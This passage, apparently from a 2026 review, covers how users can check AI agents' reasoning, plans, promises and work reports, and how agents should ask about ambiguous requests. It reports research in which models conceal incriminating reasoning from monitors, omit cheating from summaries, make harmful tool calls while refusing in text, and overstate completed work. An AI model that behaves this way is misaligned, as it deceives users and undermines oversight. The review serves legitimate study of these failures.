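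Planted hints are artificial, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in real conversations. They judged an explanation by whether it predicted what the model did when they edited the prompt. In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" misled the model Gemma into misstating a function's range. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". In another case, a model made up a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to reply with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

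The same test would work on a shared drive. If an agent says it archived a file because "nobody has opened this for three years", a tester can change the last-opened date and see whether the agent still archives the file. At one to two dollars per investigation, the test suits a developer's audit better than everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues ran their method on reasoning models and found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of its behavior, so looking inside the model cannot yet replace the test.

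A model's reasoning can also read much the same whichever way it decides. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared what eight models wrote on 200 factual questions and found that the reasoning for opposite answers was about 96% as similar as the reasoning for the same answer. A user who reads three paragraphs about a file's age and ownership may therefore still not know whether the agent will keep it.

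*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a more hopeful finding from earlier work, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that sorts two hundred files over many steps probably depends on its written notes more than a model that answers a quiz question does, so the problem may be smaller for agents than the hint experiments suggest.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI based this mainly on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

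The news site Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often omitted or played down cheating in its summaries for users, while its reasoning described it as cheating. If other models do the same, products that show a summary and hide the reasoning give users the less candid account.

### Stated decisions

Agents follow their stated decisions much more reliably when they state them just before acting. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker. Before each move, some of them wrote their decision on a separate line, which a program could compare with the move. The two disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to extract decisions from the models' free text, the mismatch appeared to be 22 to 26%. Most of that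 was measurement error, because the text can mention more than one move, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger."

Claude Haiku 4.5's weakest step was going from its reasoning to a decision. It broke its own stated rule in roughly one decision in nine, almost always on the side of caution. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically halved that rate. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule to raise at anything above about 22%, but then called, the more cautious move, because the hand was "marginal". *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise traces some failures in simple grid worlds to the step from information to action, since the agent already had the information it needed. A user therefore has better grounds for believing what an agent says it will do next than its explanation of why.

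Promises about later behavior are less informative, even from agents that mostly keep them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents to commit to a policy and then put them under pressure to break it. Every agent made a strong commitment in every run, but 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, ended in a violation. The agents that broke the policy had made the same promise as those that kept it, so an operator could not have used the promise to tell them apart.

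A model's words and actions sometimes contradict each other in the same response. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test in several languages, examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model made a harmful call while its text refused the request or objected to it. The rate was about 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model declines to explain how to access patient records but queries them when it has the tool.

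An announcement can also be true but leave out what matters. In Zhang, Febbo and Saini's simulated trading firm, a manager agent reviewed two traders and divided capital between them. When the firm's founder attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the traders' shares grew from 0.55 to 0.85 out of a total of 2.0. Yet the manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in only 0.3% of its messages. The simulation used a single model, and the effect becomes doubtful if the pressure level with the largest gap is excluded. Even so, the paper's advice to watch the allocations as well as the messages is sensible.

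### Reports of finished work

Agents' statements about what they have achieved are the least reliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. In one respect, these reports matter more than announcements of intent, because many users hand over a task and read only the report.

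Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then retracted. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken, when it took them, or what a particular action had changed. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work accomplished. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded instructions that began with a comment, which all of them did. Another agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

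These proportions come from mistakes that users caught, so subtler kinds of false claim are probably underrepresented. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of four more messages from the user and 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and wrote a final report. The record contradicted nine of these reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In terms of the earlier calculation, agents often report unfinished work as done and seldom make the opposite error.

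### Costly signals

More explanation may not help a user who suspects the agent of bad intent. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, argue that explanations can show an agent's abilities but cannot settle doubts about its intent, because a user who thinks the agent is lying will doubt the explanation too. They instead use signaling theory, in which a signal is credible because an untrustworthy sender would lose too much by faking it.

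Their example is a cleaning robot in a house whose owner keeps valuables in a safe. The owner expects the robot to leave the safe alone. Rani and colleagues write each such expectation as an action that is off limits in a particular situation. They measure mistrust by the chance that the robot will break one of these rules, averaged over all the ways of behaving that the owner thinks it might be following. The robot can reduce mistrust in two ways:

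- **Preemptive commitment:** it puts itself in a position from which it cannot break the rule, for example by locking the door to the room with the safe.
- **Legible avoidance:** it makes clear at every step that it is not after the safe, for example by moving away from that room early and taking another route to its destination.

To plan a commitment, the method first models a hypothetical agent whose only reward comes from breaking the rules. The real robot receives a heavy penalty as long as this agent can still expect a reward. When the expected reward reaches zero, no sequence of actions can lead to a violation, and the robot returns to its normal task. Legible avoidance takes more computation, but on several measures participants in a user study preferred it to both preemptive commitment and the most efficient behavior.

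On a shared drive, commitment looks like the better choice. The agent can give up its permission to delete files, and the user can confirm this in the drive's settings. Rani and colleagues mention a worry that AI weakens many signals by making them easy to produce. This signal still works however easy it is to produce, because an agent without the permission cannot delete anything, as long as it cannot restore the permission itself. Avoidance would be less convincing than in a house, because an agent that has stayed out of a folder for an hour can open it in an instant.

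### Checking words against actions

An agent that gives up its permission to delete files shows that it will not delete them. It needs words to say that it will skip anything shared with people outside the company, or why it drew the line at three years instead of two, because hardly any action can express such conditions and reasons. An announcement also gives the user something to check. If the agent announces that it will move 200 files to the archive, the user can compare the next command with the announcement, and after enough of these checks the user knows how far to believe the agent. The user can't check "I have been careful with your data" in this way. If an action is irreversible, the user has to make the comparison before the command runs.

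An interface can show each announcement next to the tool call it describes. The program running the model receives the call before executing it, so it can print "Move 214 files from Reports to Archive" beside "I'm archiving the old reports", or Anna's full email address beside "I'll send Anna the invoice". The program should take these details from the call, because a second sentence from the model might repeat a mistake in the first. Li and colleagues advise against mixing levels of detail in one message, which is a reason to keep the announcement and the details of the call in separate fields.

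The details matter because they vary from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured agents' consistency when they repeated the same task. On a scale where 1 means identical behavior, they scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for the arguments they passed to those tools. The variation in arguments did not predict failure, but a user who sees only "Move files" still cannot tell which files this run will move.

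Software can make part of the comparison. Wang's poker results suggest having the agent state its decision in a fixed form, because a program that tries to extract the decision from free text will raise many false alarms. The display must also match what runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that a call can change on its way from the model to the tool, and that an ordinary trace does not record what each intermediate stage received. It is therefore safest to read the command at the last point before it takes effect.

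Showing the command would have exposed few of the false claims that Yang and colleagues studied, because most of those agents had made the edits they described, but the edits did not have the promised effect. Checking such claims requires looking at the result, for example by counting the files now in the archive or testing the repaired program. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

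A display can accurately describe an action the user didn't want. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a safeguard that ties a payment to a named recipient and detects any later substitution. It cannot detect that the agent misread the request and chose the wrong recipient from the start. *SPEAR* (2026) makes a similar point about a travel agent that reports "Your flight is confirmed" when the booking exists but may not meet the user's constraints. Showing the full email address next to "I'll send Anna the invoice" helps because only the user knows which Anna they meant.

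## Previewing a plan before the agent starts

A plan preview gathers an agent's announcements into one list of intended steps, which the user can edit or approve before any of them runs. If the plan for the shared drive includes archiving the old files, the user can remove that step before the agent changes anything. Without a preview, people have little say in the plan. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users of existing agents had no control over the plan's quality after their first prompt and often felt trapped in a poor one.

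Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now offer a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the project, drafts a plan and waits for approval before it edits any code. Microsoft's Excel assistant has one too. Its designers drew on *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study in which 24 people felt they collaborated better with a spreadsheet agent when they could plan with it first.

### From draft to execution

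Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator divides the work among several specialized agents. A task goes through five stages:

1. The user types a request. If the Orchestrator judges it unclear, it asks a question first.
2. The Orchestrator drafts a plan. Each step has a title, a line of detail and the name of the agent that will carry it out.
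3. The user edits the steps directly, asks for changes in the chat or has the Orchestrator write a new plan. This continues until the user presses "Accept Plan".
4. The Orchestrator works through the steps. In each round it checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense.
5. If the plan no longer makes sense, the Orchestrator drafts another and asks the user to approve it.

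Plans are usually short. In a plan for making a table of recent papers on computer-use agents, the first step has a web agent search for the papers, and the second has a coding agent write their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links to a file. Mozannar and colleagues chose to write plans in plain sentences because users can read and edit them, although a plan written as a program would be more flexible.

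A preview can prompt the user to share knowledge that the agent would not have thought to ask for. For example, if someone asks for a Surface laptop charger, the agent may reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The agent has no reason to ask a question because the request is clear, but a user who sees the plan can correct it in a few words.

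Seven of the twelve people who tried the system edited plans before execution, usually to add personal preferences. Four remarked that the agent followed its plan faithfully, and three were disappointed that the agent did not take up their changes. Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. With the simulated user, the agent completed 51.9% of tasks, up from 30.3%. This increase does not isolate the effect of the preview, because the simulated user could also help during execution and supplied an answer itself when the agent had none.

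*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar system for scientists that puts the plan inside the document they are working on. It differs from Magentic-UI mainly in that planning and execution alternate. Users can run a single step, correct its result and rewrite the steps that follow. They can also do any step themselves, such as choosing the first few papers before the agent searches for more.

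Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa in a lab study and edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. They found it easier to steer than a chat window connected to the same agent (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5) and about as easy to use, but no more useful overall. The chat window had no editable plan, so the comparison cannot separate the value of seeing a plan from the value of changing it halfway. In the lab, most participants left every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. When seven of the researchers used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and strategic decisions.

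### Wrong plans that look normal

Users who review a plan compare it with the one they would have expected, so they are judging its explicability. Zhang and colleagues penalize an unexpected plan whether or not it is right. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan can be explicable even to an observer who is mistaken about the agent's goal, as long as the plan would also achieve the goal the observer has in mind.

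Suppose the agent on the shared drive proposes this plan:

1. List all files on the drive.
2. Select the files that nobody has modified for three years.
3. Create a folder called "Archive".
4. Move the selected files into it.
5. Report how many files it moved.

In step 2, the agent wrongly assumes that nobody uses a file that nobody has modified. The company's contract template may have gone unchanged for five years even though the sales team opens it every day. Most users would approve this plan because they would have written a similar one. They would be more likely to object if the agent proposed to download every file and upload it again, even if it picked the right files. A preview therefore helps users catch unusual plans, but they can miss a wrong plan that looks ordinary.

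A line such as "I assume that nobody needs a file that has not changed for three years" would give the user something to disagree with. Plans seldom make such statements prominent. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), coding agents' plan files most often contain the steps, the files involved and the tests. The missing fact may also be in something the agent has not read. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed a developer whose agent had planned to use a component that the company's network rules made unusable. Another team had documented the relevant rule deep in its wiki.

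### An experiment with 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch such errors and whether their involvement improves the result. The 248 participants, recruited online, each did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Half could edit the agent's plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the other half could not change it. Separately, about half could supervise the execution, where they saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

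He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement and detail. The last four columns of the table give the share of correct results, grouped by the stages participants could influence.

| Task | Risk | Plan as drafted | Plan after editing | Neither stage | Planning only | Execution only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
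| Pay a credit card bill | High | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | High | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Low | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Low | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It significantly improved only the currency plan and significantly damaged four others, including all three that had been perfect. For the alarms, this damage also made the results worse.

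The currency task shows how a flawed plan can look normal. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the agent put both transactions into one step. That step would make sense to a person, but the agent could turn each main step into only one action, so it always left out a transaction. The tutorial explained this limit, and the interface had a button for splitting steps. Even so, at most 13% of the participants who could edit the plan got the right result.

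Supervising the execution helped significantly only with the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who saw the choice before it took effect could replace it, though most did not. Participants who could influence both planning and execution had the highest average accuracy, but they were only two percentage points ahead of those who could influence neither, and the difference was not significant.

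Neither kind of involvement helped people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average was only about 50% in all four groups because people trusted nearly every plan. Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Calibrated trust in the execution was about 65% and also did not vary with involvement.

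Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the execution also added to the workload. Involvement in either stage lowered people's confidence in that stage. This did not make them better at telling right results from wrong ones, although lower confidence might have been healthy given that almost half of the results were wrong. One participant wrote that planning was hard and added, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

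All three high-risk tasks started with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with perfect ones, so the experiment cannot show whether people review a plan more carefully when more is at stake. The stakes were also low, since the tasks moved no real money and a correct plan earned a bonus of five pence.

### Findings that may outlast the model

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use in late 2026. Even when it had a perfect plan, about a third of its results were wrong, mostly because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Those error rates are weak evidence about current agents. Editing a plan may also do less damage now, because a stronger model can often make sense of an untidy step, and few products still require one action per step.

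People's trust in a tidy, plausible plan is more likely to have lasted, since it depends more on the reader than on the model. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who used recent coding agents, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. This was often reasonable, because they could undo the change or planned to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. But another skipped a section that would have saved half an hour during deployment. In the Magentic-UI tests reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who accepted a wrong answer also often cited the agent's "reasonable" process.

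Reviewing plans will also probably keep taking effort as models improve, but the benefit may change. A larger share of plans will be right from the start, so users will have less to fix. The remaining errors will probably be ones that both a capable model and a competent person overlook, like the assumption about unmodified files.

### Why users reject more plans than permissions

Users of a current product seem to be much more critical. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely and often approve permission requests by reflex, although it adds that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The figures support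 the article's case for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

A plausible explanation is that users pay closer attention to plans. They see a plan once, just after describing the task, while they are still thinking about it, whereas permission requests interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times. But the gap could arise even if users paid equal attention to both, because a plan contains many decisions and one objection is enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of individual decisions, they would reject 39% of plans containing 16 independent decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶). A plan for a new software feature can easily contain that many.

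Plans may also need changing more often because developers tend to plan the tasks that an agent is more likely to misunderstand. The developers Felder and colleagues interviewed often gave small changes straight to the agent and saved planning for large or unfamiliar work.

Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it. In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, 16 developers used the standard plan modes of Claude Code and Codex until they were satisfied. The agents presented 39 plans, and the developers sent back 21 of them with requests. Some requests concerned only the presentation. Refusing permission for an action, by contrast, usually means the user thinks it is wrong or unsafe.

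The rejection rate also depends on the product. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans and so rejected 18%, compared with 39% for Claude Code. The 39% figure shows that people don't approve plans automatically, but not how many of the rejected plans were wrong or how many wrong plans were among the 61% that users accepted. Finding out would require planting known errors in plans, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in permission requests.

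### Drawing attention to assumptions

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in plans for writing tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

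Overreliance was lowest among participants who looked for assumptions, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" question, not against no question. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks even associated the assumption question with less accurate feedback than no question. The evidence for the assumption question is therefore weak. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to what works.

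Felder and colleagues' system, Waypoint, has the agent list its assumptions. Each one has a label showing whether it rests on the existing code, an outside source, a check still to come or nothing. The user can reject an assumption or comment on it. The 16 developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with a standard plan mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With Waypoint, they made 15 requests about how the software should behave, compared with 7 in the standard mode, and 20 about tests and evidence, compared with 6. They also spent 18 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.

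Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the project and the plan. The researchers then had the agents implement all 32 plans. Every implementation passed their tests of the required behavior, as did 16 implementations made without a plan. The tests did not cover the visible interface, so they could have missed some benefits. The study shows that a better preview leads to more specific feedback and more confidence, but it does not show that a better preview prevents errors.

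### What changes after approval

An agent can make its preview more informative by listing the drive before it drafts the plan. Step 2 can then name the 214 files it has selected and show when someone last opened each one. A user who sees that somebody opened the contract template yesterday has a good chance of noticing the mistake. Listing the drive doesn't change any files.

Some problems can be discovered only when the agent acts. A product may have sold out, or the agent may not have permission to move another department's files. Some steps also involve choosing between options the agent hasn't found yet. The plan for the trip to Japan could include choosing an itinerary, but nobody could check the choice until the agent had found some itineraries. Cocoa deals with this by letting the user stop after a step and revise the rest. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants could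 not change the plan once execution had begun, so someone who then noticed a missing transaction could not add a step for it.

Agents also depart from approved plans when no new obstacle arises. Felder and colleagues checked whether the finished code followed the requests that developers had added to their plans. With the standard plan modes, the agents did not follow 7 of 18 requests. One developer had asked for a shared component so that the agent would not have to change 83 places in the code separately. The agent created the component, connected it in one place and edited the others individually, across 34 files. With Waypoint, which also has the agent record evidence for each commitment it can check, the agents did not follow 2 of 33 requests. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but in both cases the approved plan did not reliably show what the agent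 went on to do.

An agent that openly revises its plan has to decide whether to ask for approval again. Magentic-UI changed its plan in about half of the tasks on one set of difficult web puzzles, and asking about every change would soon become tiresome. Three of its 12 test users found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested. Three also wanted to see more clearly what had changed.

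Felder and colleagues treat approval as permission for one particular proposal, so the agent should ask again if the scope, assumptions or evidence changes. On the shared drive, an agent that cannot move a locked file could skip it and mention this in its report. If the archive runs out of space, the agent should give the user a new plan before deleting duplicates to make room, because the user approved only moving files.

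## Expressing uncertainty and asking about ambiguous instructions

A robot arm can show doubt by hesitating. If it slows down between two cups, a person nearby may guess that it doesn't know which one they want, and can point. A pause in software tells the user much less, because it looks the same as a slow network. An agent on the shared drive has to put its doubt into words, and it could do this in four ways:

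- state a confidence: "I'm 80% sure you want the old files archived";
- list its assumptions: "I'm treating files untouched for three years as old";
- offer alternatives: "I can archive these files, compress them or delete them";
- ask: "Do you still need anything from before 2023?"

An agent can express uncertainty by stating its confidence, listing its assumptions, or asking a question. A confidence level alone is the least useful, since the user learns that something may be wrong but not what. The user can correct a listed assumption, but of the three, only a question makes the agent wait for an answer. In such a question, the agent asks what the user wants, whereas in a confirmation prompt it asks the user to approve an action it has already chosen.

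### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent asked to tidy some files may be unsure what the user means by "tidy". Or it may know that the user wants the files archived but not whether it can move them on that drive. Only the user can settle what they meant, but the agent can often find out whether it can move the files by checking the drive's permissions or moving a single file.

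Agents that report their confidence usually give one number, which mixes uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the next action. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report the two separately. Request uncertainty ran from 0, for a request with exactly one correct reading, to 1, for a request that lacked critical details. Action confidence was the agent's estimate of how likely its next step was to bring the task closer to completion. The agent had to ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty reached 0.5.

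Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a product's color from half of the requests. The measure was F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague requests and few of the complete ones. On the household tasks, F1 was 73% higher when agents reported two numbers instead of one. With the extra reporting, average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the models used part of their reasoning to debate the request instead of working on it.

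*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) addresses only uncertainty about actions. It estimates whether a computer-use agent's click will land in the right place, and proposes using the estimate to trigger clarification or human review. Asking the user would seldom help with a badly aimed click, though, because the agent mainly needs to look at the screen again.

### When a question is worth asking

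An agent should ask when

chance of a wrong reading × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the request, and a misreading would waste 50 minutes. The expected loss is 10 minutes, so the agent should ask a question that takes the user 2 minutes to answer. If the user could undo the mistake in 3 minutes, the expected loss would be only 0.6 minutes, and the agent should go ahead without asking. The chance of a misreading would have to exceed 4% to justify the question in the first case and 67% in the second.

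This simple rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter and that the agent has only one sensible way to proceed without it. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version. The agent drafts a few questions and, for each one, samples plausible replies with their probabilities. The question's value is

Σ P(reply) × V(after the reply) − V(now) − cost of the question

where V is the expected result of the best action available. The agent asks the question with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats this until no question has a positive value or it has used up its allowance.

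The value of asking depends heavily on the best action available without an answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user wants the old files deleted and a 20% chance that they want to keep them. If the agent deletes files the user wanted, the user loses 50 minutes, so the expected loss from deleting is 10 minutes. If it archives files the user wanted gone, the user takes 3 minutes to delete the archive, so the expected loss from archiving is 2.4 minutes. Without an answer, the agent should therefore archive the files, even though the user probably wants them deleted. Asking takes 2 minutes and avoids that 2.4-minute expected loss, so it saves only 0.4 minutes on average. If three in ten users couldn't answer the question, it would not be worth asking.

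A question is also useless if every answer would lead to the same action. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this idea to programming by looking for questions whose answers would change the code. With a limit of five questions per task, it had the highest F1 of four methods on each of the four models tested.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

All of these calculations need a trustworthy probability. KnowNo, a method for robots that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gets by without one. In their example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method has four steps:

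1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the program reads off the probability that the model gave to each.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose among them.

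The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's scores to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example situations, label the right answer in each and note how much probability the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, they set the threshold so that the right answer reaches it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both reach the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot goes ahead with it.

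The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, with 99% confidence that the examples were not an unlucky sample. For tasks with several steps, it scores each example by the model's worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later robot planner, uses the same scoring.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which favored the letters D and E, the method still reached its target, but the share of tasks that needed a question rose from 67% to 86%.

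It also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption did not always hold in a trial with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot ended up with a correct plan in 87% of cases, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to execute the plan. Without help, it completed 51%.

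KnowNo also omits the half of the ask-or-act rule that concerns how serious a mistake would be. It counts heating a metal bowl and fetching the wrong soda as equal failures, so a designer would need to set stricter thresholds for more serious mistakes. The guarantee can also require a lot of human help. A robot arm sorting food by a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%, asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

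For software agents, the assumption about the distribution is probably the hardest to meet, because users keep making new kinds of requests and providers keep updating their models. Changing a model's settings can also violate it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the numerical precision of its weights. These changes alone made the calibrated guarantees unreliable across eight small models. Matsnev also points out that many commercial models don't provide the probabilities KnowNo needs.

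### Stated confidence

A developer without access to these probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but these numbers tend to be much too high. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. The average gap ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, where 0 means the two match.

Such a gap can reverse the decision to ask. If a mistake wastes 50 minutes and a question takes 2, an agent that reports 97% confidence will go ahead without asking, because its expected loss is only 1.5 minutes. But if it is right in only 60% of such cases, the expected loss is 20 minutes. However, Matsnev measured the gap by whether the whole task succeeded, so it may overstate how often the agent misread the request.

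The separate estimates of request uncertainty were also unreliable, and they varied with the task. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague requests, and when it asked, the request was vague 94% of the time. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the vague requests, and when it asked, the request was vague only 27% of the time. Asking at random would have done better, since half of the requests were vague. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the vague shopping requests, and 69% of its questions were justified. No single threshold worked best for every model and task, so a developer would have to tune it for each combination.

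### How often agents notice what is missing

Researchers usually test whether agents ask when they should by taking a task that agents can already do, removing information from the instructions and providing a simulated user that can supply it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define how short a quick stop is. The simulated user answers only questions that target one of the gaps. A task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeds.

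| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
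| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The models missed most of the gaps in programming tasks, where they tended to rely on common patterns instead of asking. The benchmark requires an agent to close every gap to solve a task, so an agent that noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time would notice all four in only 41% of attempts.

Newer models do far better. In the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%, while GPT-5.4 remains at 10%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved. They are not strictly comparable with the April results, since Claude Opus 4.6 has risen from 24% to 38% although the model is the same. But changes in testing don't explain most of the improvement. Models also seem to be able to learn to ask through training. Trinh and colleagues rewarded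 a smaller model for targeted questions, and it got better at both asking and solving tasks, including tasks in the domain it had not trained on.

Progress on this benchmark may not extend to every kind of gap in instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions missing or ambiguous. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents succeeded in 77% of runs with full instructions and in 13% when the instructions left out the goal. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which data the agent must not open, agents finished the work as often as with full instructions, but every run that finished the work broke the restriction.

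That last result is partly built into the test, since an agent cannot reliably obey a rule it has never seen. But users do forget to mention such rules, and nothing then prompts the agent to ask, because it can proceed without a restriction but not without a goal. When instructions were vague or incomplete, agents asked questions in only 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth. The simulated users never replied, so Huang and colleagues used the runs with full instructions to estimate the benefit of an answer. Answers to the questions that agents did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points for missing goals but by only 3 for missing restrictions. They advise users to state restrictions and goals first.

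A vague phrase can make missing information harder to notice than leaving the phrase out would. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting it could lead them to ask. "Tidy" is vague in the same way. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that had to share notes with someone the user hardly knew. The instruction didn't mention an access level, and the agent left the setting at "Full Access".

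### What good questions achieve and needless ones cost

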